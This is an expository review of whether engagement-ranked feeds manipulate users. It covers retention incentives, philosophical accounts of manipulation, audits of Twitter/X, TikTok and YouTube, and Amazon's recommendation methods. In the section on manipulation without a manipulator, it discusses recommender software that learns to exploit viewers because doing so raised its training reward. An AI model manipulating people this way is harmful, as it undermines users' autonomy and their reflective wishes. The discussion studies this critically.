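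Luo and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence of preference shift. In the two-day example, seeing outrage raises the man's chance of clicking from 0.4 to 0.8, whereas Luo and colleagues argue that users' appetite for celebrities was already high and the software learned this. The records would look similar in either case. The experiment randomised who saw the campaign but not whether the software could learn from it, so their explanation rests on details such as which kinds of video spread afterwards and which users responded most. They describe the outcome as a better match between videos and users. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a reason for caution about that description, because someone still watching celebrity videos at 3 a.m. may be acting on impulse.

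### When long-term retention protects users

Defenders of engagement ranking have a good reply to the Feed X example. Companies want people to come back next month, and people will abandon a feed they regret, so a company that optimises for retention should drop Feed X without having to ask about regret. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a similar incentive. In its model, a user's interest declines with extended use, so even a company that cares only about long-term engagement can have a reason to suggest a break.

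How well the reply works depends on timing. Suppose a woman opens the app once a day and takes three days to notice that Feed X is bad for her. She quits after 30 items. On Feed Y she would see two items a day and keep coming back, which makes 28 items after two weeks and 60 after thirty days. A company that measures for two weeks picks Feed X, and one that measures for a month picks Feed Y. If she needs ten days to notice, Feed Y takes 50 days to draw level. If she never notices, or notices and cannot stay away, it never does. (Experiments have measured such self-control problems directly.)

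Companies try to measure return visits. Pinterest tested a system that predicts whether people will come back to a post, with about 12 million users in each group over two months, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited posts rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. But *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that retention is hard to train on because return visits are rare, come late and are hard to attribute to any single recommendation. The paper therefore looks for early behaviour, such as saving a post, that tends to come before a lasting rise in use. So a system that aims at long-term engagement may still be trained on people's immediate behaviour.

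Most companies rely on short tests in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, report that everyone at the workshop agreed that platforms prioritise long-term results. But tests typically last between three days and three months, often two weeks or less, and staff extrapolate the long-term results from them.

Some of the long tests support the reply. Facebook switched off several of its quality rules, including rules against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. When Facebook sent users only the relevant notifications,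 time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), from an earlier workshop with seven major platforms, also concluded that measures other than engagement can improve results for both companies and society.

However, the same experts agreed that such reversals are rare outside a few areas, such as content quality. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. This is a problem for the retention reply, which assumes that some changes that do well in the short term do badly in the long term. If that seldom happens, then either few of the changes that raise engagement cause regret, or regret seldom makes people leave. These tests cannot show which, because they measure use but not satisfaction. Two months may also be too short to detect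 a reversal like the one in Facebook's clickbait test. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on long-term effects is scarce.

Companies can also miss the people who leave. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term while lowering total value, because some users have left. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that session lengths describe only the people who still return, so a platform should count how many do.

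The reply holds when people notice that a feed is bad for them and are able to leave, and when the company measures for long enough and counts those who left. Even then, it guarantees users little benefit. A user has no reason to quit if the benefits of her visits almost equal the drawbacks, and in the cold-turkey case maximising engagement leaves her at that point.

Retention offers no such protection against preference shift and may make matters worse. In the two-day example, the company favours outrage only because it looks beyond the first day. The man is more likely to click on the second day than on the first, so a company that checks whether he is still engaged will find that he is. To detect the change in his preferences, it would have to compare what he wants now with what he wanted before, or with what similar people who saw a different feed want.

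## Philosophical arguments over whether feeds manipulate

Even if a company made that comparison and found that its feed had changed what a man wants, the feed might not have manipulated him, since teachers, friends and novels also change what people want. Philosophers disagree about what else has to be true for a change to count as manipulation.

Three hypothetical users make it easier to compare their answers. An engineer who wrote a video app's ranking code knows exactly how it works, but still scrolls through the app for an hour every night. A student uses an app from a start-up whose staff trained its software on watch time because they had that data, and never thought of exploiting anyone. A retired birdwatcher has a feed full of birdsong, and has thought about whether she wants it and decided that she does.

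### Hidden influence

In the account that other writers on the subject most often start from, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue roughly as follows:

1. To manipulate someone is to influence her decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them.
2. Platforms record enough about their users to find such weaknesses, and can adapt what each user sees accordingly.
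3. People stop noticing an app once they are used to it, so its influence on them easily stays hidden.
4. Covert influence leads people to act towards ends they have not chosen, or for reasons that are not their own.
5. So platforms are well placed to manipulate users, and they harm users' autonomy when they do.

Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily find out by trying. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion takes away options, but both usually happen in the open, which separates them from manipulation. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a doctor's ad on a health website, but they would object if a psychiatrist's ad went to people who seemed depressed, at the hours when they felt worst.

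By this definition, nobody manipulates the engineer, even though she regrets her evenings. Susser and colleagues reason that once a person knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. Nobody manipulates the student either, because the start-up did not intend to exploit him. The birdwatcher's case depends on how she came by her feed. If the company used hidden methods to get her interested in birdsong, it harmed her by the way it influenced her decision, even though she is glad of the result. Susser and colleagues compare her to someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight, who would be happy but also confused and suspicious about the cause.

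The verdict on the engineer is the hardest to accept, because the next video holds her attention even though she knows why it does.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk bases his objection in *(Online) Manipulation* on cases like that of Zaire, an expert in online ad targeting who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows how and why they reach her and does her best to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the advertisers are openly manipulating her.

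He also has an argument that does not rely on intuitions about examples. If manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it. But whether the salesman is manipulative should depend on what he does, not on how alert his customer is. The hiddenness view could also lead governments to educate the public when they should be dealing with the salesman. Its defenders could reply that an attempt to hide is enough. That would answer the argument about the salesman, but not the example of Zaire, whose advertisers conceal nothing from her.

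By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons she may have for doing it. A friend who says "watch this, it explains your tax bill" is not manipulating by this definition, because he has picked words that show the reason to watch. A company that sends a notification to increase engagement "no matter what" meets the definition even if the message turns out to be useful. Klenk originally called this disregard "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it "indifference", because people took the first word to mean that manipulators are lazy.

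On this view, the company manipulates the engineer if it picks videos to keep her watching and does not care whether they give her a reason to watch. It also manipulates the birdwatcher if it would just as readily have shown her street fights had they held her attention longer. Many people will find this second result odd. Klenk can reply that manipulation, as he defines it, is often permissible. Parents routinely manipulate small children in this sense, and he accepts that much buying and selling counts too. But then calling a feed manipulative is only a weak criticism, and a critic has to explain separately why this instance of manipulation is bad.

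### Manipulation without a manipulator

The start-up's staff aimed for watch time and never asked whether their videos gave the student reasons to watch. Klenk says that such indifference need not be conscious, so he can probably count them as manipulators. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, doubts that this approach works in general, because standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or an attitude, and in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can find one. Graff concludes that we need a different analysis of what is wrong with such feeds.

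An alternative is to drop the requirement of intention and count a feed as manipulative whenever it changes people's desires in a way that bypasses their judgement. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, gives a counterexample. Another person triggers a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The desire bypasses his judgement, but the other person has not manipulated him. The post still maintains that a better version of the intention-free view can work.

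The difference between Daniel and the student may be that Daniel's desire is an accident. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, from the same blog, considers only non-accidental influence and allows that recommender systems can exert it without intent. The start-up's software shows the student cliffhangers because they kept earlier viewers watching. If they had not, training would have led it to show something else. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) calls this an incentive, meaning that the behaviour increases the system's reward in training. The paper treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four separate dimensions of manipulation. This seems the most useful way to describe the student's feed, which has the incentive but not the intent. Whether to call it manipulation is then partly a question of definition, but the answer matters for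 laws that depend on proving intent.

### Small effects on many people

These accounts each concern one user at a time, and the effect on one user is usually small. In *Measuring Automated Influence*, Susser and Grimaldi (2021) describe an experiment in which ads matched to people's personalities were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the ads bought anything, but the ads reached more than 3.5 million people, so the number of buyers could still be large.

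Suppose ten million people vote in an election, and a change to a feed's ranking leads one voter in 200 to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 50,000 votes and changes the margin by 100,000. Almost all the voters can truthfully say that the feed did not affect their vote, and the few who switched may have been undecided anyway. If anything is wrong here, it is that a handful of unelected people have the power to shift an election.

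This objection still applies in all three cases. The engineer's understanding of the feed does not protect other voters. The birdwatcher endorses her own feed, but she cannot consent on other people's behalf to the company's influence over them. The start-up would also have this power if it grew large enough, even though nobody there has thought of using it. The objection therefore has little to do with manipulation. A newspaper owner who persuaded one voter in 200 with honest editorials would hold the same power, and the complaint against both the owner and the company would be that no one can hold them to account for it.

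### Desires about desires

A smoker can want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call the wish a second-order desire, because it is a desire about another desire. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, builds an argument about feeds on this distinction:

1. People are true to themselves, in one important sense, when they act on desires that they endorse.
2. Feeds choose what to show mainly from users' behaviour.
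3. The same behaviour fits many different second-order desires.
4. So feeds cannot track those desires, and they frustrate them by design.

The third step extends the familiar point that watch time does not show whether someone enjoyed a video. Brown adds that it does not show whether the viewer thinks such videos waste their time and would rather see something else.

The final step doesn't follow from the others alone. A feed with no information about a person's second-order desires will sometimes satisfy them by luck, as the birdwatcher's feed may. Expecting the feed to drift away from them requires also assuming, as the model of impulsive and reflective selves does, that people often wish they weren't drawn to what holds their attention. The second step also needs qualifying, because X subtracts points for a predicted "not interested" response and YouTube runs surveys, and both carry some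 information about what users want to want. Brown's argument is strongest against feeds that give such signals little weight.

Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict, whom he described as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him", explains why someone could feel powerless without being deceived. An engineer who wrote a feed's algorithm could still find it hard to stop using the feed. Nothing is hidden from her, so telling her more about the algorithm would not help. She wishes that she wanted to stop, but the software can register that wish only if she stops. Each night that she fails, she gives the software another hour of data that favours showing her more of the same.

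Brown has no such complaint about the birdwatcher, even if the feed gave her the interest, because people often discover or form their second-order desires in response to a prompt. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. His worry is that people may misread such prompts. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London, who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must behave like one. She distances herself from her family, although the software had selected the posts based only on her neighbourhood. He therefore wants users to get explanations for recommendations as well as control over their feeds. He also concedes that too much control could have a drawback, because House would probably never have asked for those playlists.

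### Editors, exits and habits

A defender of feeds can answer that such influence is ordinary. Newspaper editors choose front pages partly to sell papers, and advertisers have always played on vanity and fear. Susser and Grimaldi agree that influence as such is "neither good nor bad". They think people are independent when they understand more or less how they are influenced and can reflect on their reasons and endorse them. This is easier with a newspaper than with a feed, because everyone who buys the paper gets the same front page, so readers can compare it with a rival's and critics can attack it. A feed differs from person to person and adapts to each one's weak spots, and usually nobody else sees it. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. Klenk cannot appeal to it, because visibility is irrelevant to his definition of manipulation. He would have to say that an editor who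 prints whatever sells is also manipulating readers, and he would probably accept that.

Another reply is that users can leave. This shows that they are not coerced, but manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves people's options open. The reply works better against Brown, since a user who dislikes her own scrolling can delete the app. But she then loses her friends' posts and the local news along with the clips she regrets, when she objected only to the order in which the app showed them.

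The most developed reply is that habits are also choices. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, reconstructs what he calls the control argument. The argument is that a stimulus can capture attention automatically, that people cannot prevent this, that apps work this way, and that the lasting loss of control is harmful. White rejects it because research in psychology no longer supports a sharp line between attention that people direct and attention that stimuli capture. Past rewards, moods and motives affect what people notice. He adds that most targeted ads fail. The click rate for banner ads was 44% when they first appeared in 1994 and is now below 1%.

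White is right that talk of hijacked brains goes too far, but the evidence from advertising is much weaker when applied to feeds. An ad has to get someone to stop what she is doing and buy something, while a feed only has to keep her scrolling. Even if people can resist a feed's pull, they may find it hard to do so every night.

White thinks feeds also harm users through value collapse, a term he takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. For example, a woman joins Twitter to make friends and comes to care about her follower count. She could attend to other things, but no longer feels much reason to. White cites an experiment in which people learned to associate a colour with money, and the colour later slowed them down in tasks where it was irrelevant. He admits that this experiment is very different from using Twitter. But if he is right, endorsement is less reassuring than Brown's account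 suggests, because the woman may sincerely endorse a feed that has narrowed what she cares about.

Like the two-selves model, Brown's account treats reflective wishes as a person's real ones. His example of a misaligned life is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. But parents can also instil second-order desires. A man who wishes he preferred documentaries to game shows may only be repeating what he heard at home. Brown would answer that authenticity also requires self-understanding, and that the man has not yet asked where his wish came from.

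### What each account needs from research

If influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, researchers need to find out what users know about it. Susser and Grimaldi suggest asking whether people are aware that a system is targeting them and understand its aims, whether it seeks out their weaknesses, how hard it is to resist, and whether they feel used once someone has explained it to them. Researchers could also explain the ranking to a random half of users and compare how long both halves keep scrolling. If there were no difference, concealment would not be keeping users on the feed.

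Testing Klenk's account requires evidence about companies. The most useful records would be about features that raised engagement but that users said they regretted, because what staff did next would show whether they cared about anything besides engagement. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a 2019 reply to Susser and colleagues that Klenk wrote with Jeff Hancock, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so even if researchers proved manipulation, they would have to test separately for a loss of autonomy.

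Testing the argument about elections requires very large experiments. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a shift of one voter in 200 in an evenly divided electorate. A study of a few thousand people that finds no effect is therefore almost no evidence against a shift that small.

To test Brown's claim, researchers would have to ask people, away from the app, which of their desires they endorse, and compare the answers with what the feed shows them over several months. They should ask before people start using the feed as well as afterwards, because if White is right about value collapse, people who have used it for years may report no conflict.

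## Audits of what social media feeds show

Researchers need a record of what feeds show to test a claim like Brown's, that feeds work against what people want on reflection. Companies rarely share one, so outsiders collect their own in audits, using browser extensions, donated data or automated accounts.

A browser extension can copy the posts on a volunteer's screen, which lets researchers study a real person's feed and ask that person about each post. But the extensions in the main audits of X run on computers, so they miss what people see on their phones. People who agree to install one may also differ from other users.

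Data donation relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to the data a platform holds about them. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, a 2023 paper based on donated files, gives two reasons for using them: people do not report their own online behaviour reliably, and scraping finds mostly popular public videos. A donated file lists what its owner watched, but not which videos the software left out or what a different feed would have offered.

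Automated accounts, or bots, follow a script, so researchers can give two of them the same history, change a single action and compare the feeds. But a script imitates a person poorly, and platforms try to remove bots. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, wanted to use some accounts with no interests as a baseline, but TikTok deleted them during the experiment.

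### Anger on Twitter

The strongest audit evidence that engagement ranking favours hostile posts comes from Twitter in February 2023. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

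Participants then rated all these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported which emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether the author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

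The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 |
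| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

An earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives some of these results as percentages. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The researchers found the same pattern when they used ratings from the language model GPT-4 instead of the participants' ratings.

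Participants said they wanted to see the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. This result matters most for the dispute over control, because it counts against the defence that ranking simply reflects people's enjoyment of angry politics. For tweets in general, participants slightly preferred the ranked feed, so the complaint that ranking goes against users' wishes holds for politics but not for everything Twitter showed.

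Twitter's ranked feed included posts from accounts users didn't follow, while the chronological feed did not, so the main results combine the effects of ranking and of a wider pool of posts. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets, keeping the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked feed, and made readers happier. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets from the other side. It cut tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, but left attacks on the opposing side at about the same level. Engagement ranking had not cut readers off from their opponents, who wrote 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological feed. Readers' feelings about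 the two sides did not differ significantly between the third feed and the ranked one.

People who say what they want from a feed may therefore get one that is more pleasant but also more one-sided. The one-sidedness may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed was far less hostile and no more one-sided. However, they had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might find polite posts from opponents that people would be glad to read.

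### Users' values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people what they care about rather than which individual tweets they want to see. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and measured their values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale of 19 values, including caring, tradition, dominance and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements identified which of these values each post expressed.

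An extension collected both the For You feed and the Following feed. The researchers looked only at posts by accounts that a participant followed, and calculated which values made a post more likely to reach For You. This left out strangers' posts, which make up a large part of the For You feed. Posts about obeying rules, national security and tradition were the most likely to reach For You, while posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature were less likely to.

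The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking of what the software promoted. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the posts of followed accounts it averaged 0.302, so people had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values. For the software's promotion of those posts it was −0.150 overall, with −0.229 among Democrats and −0.041 among Republicans. A second study found −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The negative correlation for Democrats is therefore fairly well supported, though weak, while there is hardly any correlation for Republicans.

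When Epstein and colleagues asked participants which values the feed promoted, the answers correlated positively with participants' own values, at 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats. On average, participants thought the feed matched their values better than it did, which is a reason not to rely on perceived manipulation as a measure of actual manipulation.

The paper's explanation centres on replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. But Democrats replied slightly more to posts that clashed with their values (−0.070), while Republicans replied slightly more to posts that matched theirs (0.056). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a like. So a Democrat who replies to a post that clashes with her values may be shown more posts like it, and reply to those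 too.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers recorded 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the loop causally. The pattern could also have a simpler explanation. The scores for what X promotes appear to come from all participants' feeds together, so software that pushed tradition and security on everyone would suit Republicans better than Democrats without learning anything from either group's replies. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says that users engage more with content they disagree with, which goes well beyond the paper, since likes and reposts show the opposite.

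X did not respond to a request for comment from the news site 404 Media. But the site's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, publicly replied that it was "no longer true" that the feed favoured replies. He wrote that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of what had angered them, and had therefore given more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts in July 2026. He said this cut "ragebait", posts that provoke people for attention, by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data for this fall, and the audit used feeds from 2024, so it would have to be repeated to test his claim.

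### How quickly TikTok adapts

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran bots in the phone app, where most people use TikTok. Each bot searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on its topic to the end and skipping the rest. Videos on the bot's topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, the figures were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for fitness and betting.

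The researchers next copied these accounts by replaying their viewing records to TikTok's servers, so that several accounts shared the same history. In a first test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested", about as few as for a new account. Pressing the button reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did in ten of fifteen later runs across the three topics, and the other five showed no clear difference. The button therefore works, but users have to find it in the "Share" menu or by long-pressing the video.

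Some accounts then began watching their old topic again. Among those that had only skipped, the topic came back in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It returned less often among those that had used "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which sounds more sinister than necessary, since TikTok has good reason to show recipes to an account that starts watching them again. But for someone trying to give up gambling, watching betting videos in a few weak moments could undo the effect of skipping 200 of them.

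Baumann and colleagues ran 42 bots for about a week each on TikTok's website in 2024. The feed began to favour a bot's interest after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. They estimate that 200 videos take about an hour and a half to watch. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos shown to gaming bots were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to food bots were about food. Even in the most specialised feeds, about a third of the videos were about other things, which does not fit the idea that users get trapped in a rabbit hole. But the bots liked and rewatched every matching video and followed its creator. People are less consistent, so their feeds probably adapt more slowly.

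Donated data supports that guess. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in the TikTok feeds of 220 people. They counted a video as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one the person had recently liked or watched to the end. Slightly more than half qualified. When the researchers shuffled videos between people, about 20% still qualified by chance. Allowing for this, they estimated that 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised.

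### Which actions matter most

Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds and the quarter with the least. The first group had liked 14% of the videos in their feeds and the second 3%. Videos by creators they followed made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. Watch time differed much less, at 93% and 84% of each video's length. The researchers conclude that following and liking drive personalisation most.

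That conclusion results partly from the method, because the definition of a personalised video uses likes and follows. A person who likes many videos will therefore tend to score higher on personalisation even if TikTok ignores likes. People may also press "like" more often because their feed already suits them. Audits that use bots avoid both problems because researchers decide what the bots do.

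Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, used 80 bots on each of YouTube, X and Reddit. A bot performed one kind of action five times on one topic (American football, elections or fitness). The table shows how many percentage points these actions added to the topic's share of the home page, averaged over the three topics.

| Action | YouTube | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
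| Searching | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Opening a post or video | 17.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Opening and liking it | 21.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Following an account | 4.3 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Joining a community | not tested | 0.4 | 21.7 |

On YouTube, a bot had to open a video before it could like it, and the like added only about four points to the effect of watching, although Habib and colleagues emphasise how sensitive the platform is to likes. Liking added nothing for fitness and about 13 points for elections. A YouTube user who never presses a button therefore still influences her home page through what she watches, whether she means to or not. On Reddit she would do so mainly by joining communities, which is a much more deliberate act.

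Short videos make this passive steering easier. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) found that differences in viewing time were enough to pull recommendations strongly towards a topic on Shorts, YouTube's rival to TikTok. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube favours high-engagement videos more sharply in Shorts than among longer videos. Once the study's bots watched every Short to the end, YouTube typically made every fifth one an advertisement.

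### The user or the software

None of these experiments shows whether people would have seen the same material anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed a way to test this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected the viewing histories of 125 real Americans, most of whom favoured far-right channels.

For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top suggestion beside each video, another took a random suggestion from the same list, and the last took a random video from the home page. If recommendations push people towards extremes, these three bots should have watched more partisan videos than the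 real person did.

Bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users whose viewing histories they had copied. The gap was small for people with centrist tastes and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the list beside the video after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the home page even after 90.

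Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that stories of widespread manipulation are overstated. Their results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube leads passive viewers to far-right material, at least on desktop computers since 2019, when the company changed its recommendations to show less of it. They are weaker evidence that the software doesn't matter. The real people in the study used YouTube with recommendations switched on, so the choices counted as their own include clicks on what it suggested.

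Suppose two of the 30 videos in a list of suggestions are far-right. A bot that clicks at random picks one of them once in fifteen clicks on average, while a man who is looking for them can pick one every time. The experiment would attribute the difference to his preference. He did choose the videos, but YouTube put them in front of him, and without the list he might have had to search for them or might never have known they existed.

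The findings on Twitter and YouTube are compatible because they use different comparisons. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with the posts of accounts people follow, and found more anger in the ranked feed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared following YouTube's recommendations with what people already watch, and found that the recommendations were milder for the most partisan viewers.

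The YouTube result also does not apply well to TikTok, where users of the For You page do not pick videos from a list. Audits do not show that feeds generally favour one political side. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 bots to reach the conclusion in its title, but *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) found that bots' feeds leaned Republican.

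### From exposure to effect

A bot can collect 89 betting videos, but it cannot show whether a person who watched them would lose money or regret the evening. A donated file can show that a man watched such videos until two in the morning, but not whether he meant to or whether he placed a bet the next day.

Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect on users, because they asked people how they felt after each tweet. But dislike of the other party reported right after reading a tweet may fade within minutes. Every participant also read tweets from both feeds, so the study could not measure the effect of using only one of them over time. Most audits are also too short to detect slow changes. The bots in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used the For You page for 15 days, which is long for an audit, but people use these apps for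 years.

A more partisan feed does not necessarily make its users more partisan. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube. The researchers made the recommendations more partisan for some participants, enough that an audit would have found a heavily slanted feed, but detected no polarising effect on their attitudes in the short term.

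## Amazon and other shopping sites

Shopping sites learn more than video apps do about what people think of their recommendations, because they record purchases and returns. Buying is usually more deliberate than watching, and a return is a fairly clear sign of regret. Shoppers also tend to arrive wanting something and search for it, so the software can learn from their search terms as well as their behaviour.

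Shopping sites mostly aim for purchases rather than viewing time, but a purchase can count for more or less depending on its price. In an article on ranking at the Chinese company Alibaba, the trade site PPC Land describes a common shortcut for scoring products:

score = chance of a click × chance of a purchase after a click × expected value of the order

Suppose a shopper has a 10% chance of clicking on a $20 toaster and, if she clicks, a 5% chance of buying it. Multiplying the two chances by the price gives a score of 0.10. For a $60 toaster, the chances are 6% and 4%, and the score is 0.144. The more expensive toaster ranks first, although she is only about half as likely to buy it.

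Paid placements complicate matters further because an ad for a kettle on Amazon competes with the unpaid kettle listings next to it, whereas an ad on a social feed usually offers something different from the posts around it.

### Three baskets

An obvious way to recommend products is to find customers who resemble the shopper and see what else they bought. This is slow on a site with millions of customers. Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com recommendations*, described the method that Amazon used instead, item-to-item collaborative filtering, which compares products rather than people. Suppose that a shop has had three customers:

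- Ana bought a tent, a sleeping bag and a torch.
- Ben bought a tent and a sleeping bag.
- Chloe bought a torch and a novel.

One standard measure of how closely two products go together is:

similarity = buyers of both ÷ √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second)

Only two customers bought the tent, and the same two bought the sleeping bag, so the similarity between these items is 2 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 1. For the tent and the torch it is 1 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 0.5, and for the tent and the novel it is 0. A fourth customer who puts a tent in her basket will therefore see the sleeping bag first and the torch second.

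If she starts with the torch, the shop recommends the novel first, with a similarity of 0.71, only because Chloe happened to buy both. Such coincidences matter less across millions of baskets, but they remain a problem for products that few people buy. Dividing by the number of buyers also stops a bestseller from appearing beside everything just because many people own it.

The shop can calculate these similarities in advance and look them up when a customer arrives. Linden and colleagues explain that the lookup takes no more work as the number of customers or products grows, so the method suits a very large shop. The method also needs no information about what a tent is for or whether a book is accurate.

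### What Amazon discloses now

Amazon has published nothing about its current recommendations comparable to X's weights. Its most detailed recent account, written in response to a lawsuit, covers only ads. Amazon says that hundreds of thousands of ads may compete for a single search. Its software cuts these to fewer than a thousand and ranks them by a mix of relevance and the advertiser's bid for a click. In 2024, about 92% of winning ads did not have the highest bid, and the winning bid typically ranked about 128th.

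Relevance matters a great deal in Amazon's ad system, and Amazon counts how likely the shopper is to engage with the product as part of relevance. Its ads therefore depend on predicted engagement, much as a social feed does.

Amazon also ran Inspire, a TikTok-style product feed, but has closed it. It now has an AI shopping assistant that recommends products in conversation. How much control this gives shoppers depends partly on how strongly payment affects which products the assistant names, and shoppers cannot tell that from its answers.

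### Vaccine books and Amazon's own backpacks

For *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), Juneja and Mitra ran 48 vaccine-related searches on Amazon every day for 15 days without logging in. They classified products in the top ten results by whether they promoted health misinformation, debunked it or did neither. About 10.5% promoted it and 9% debunked it. Most of the misleading products were books, but some were T-shirts with anti-vaccine slogans or supplements sold as cures for diseases.

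The recommendations on product pages were worse. Of the 1,853 different products that Amazon recommended there, about 13% promoted misinformation and 2% debunked it, a gap of 11 percentage points. Counting every repeat, Amazon made 16,815 recommendations, and the gap was about 42 points, so a few misleading products must have appeared repeatedly.

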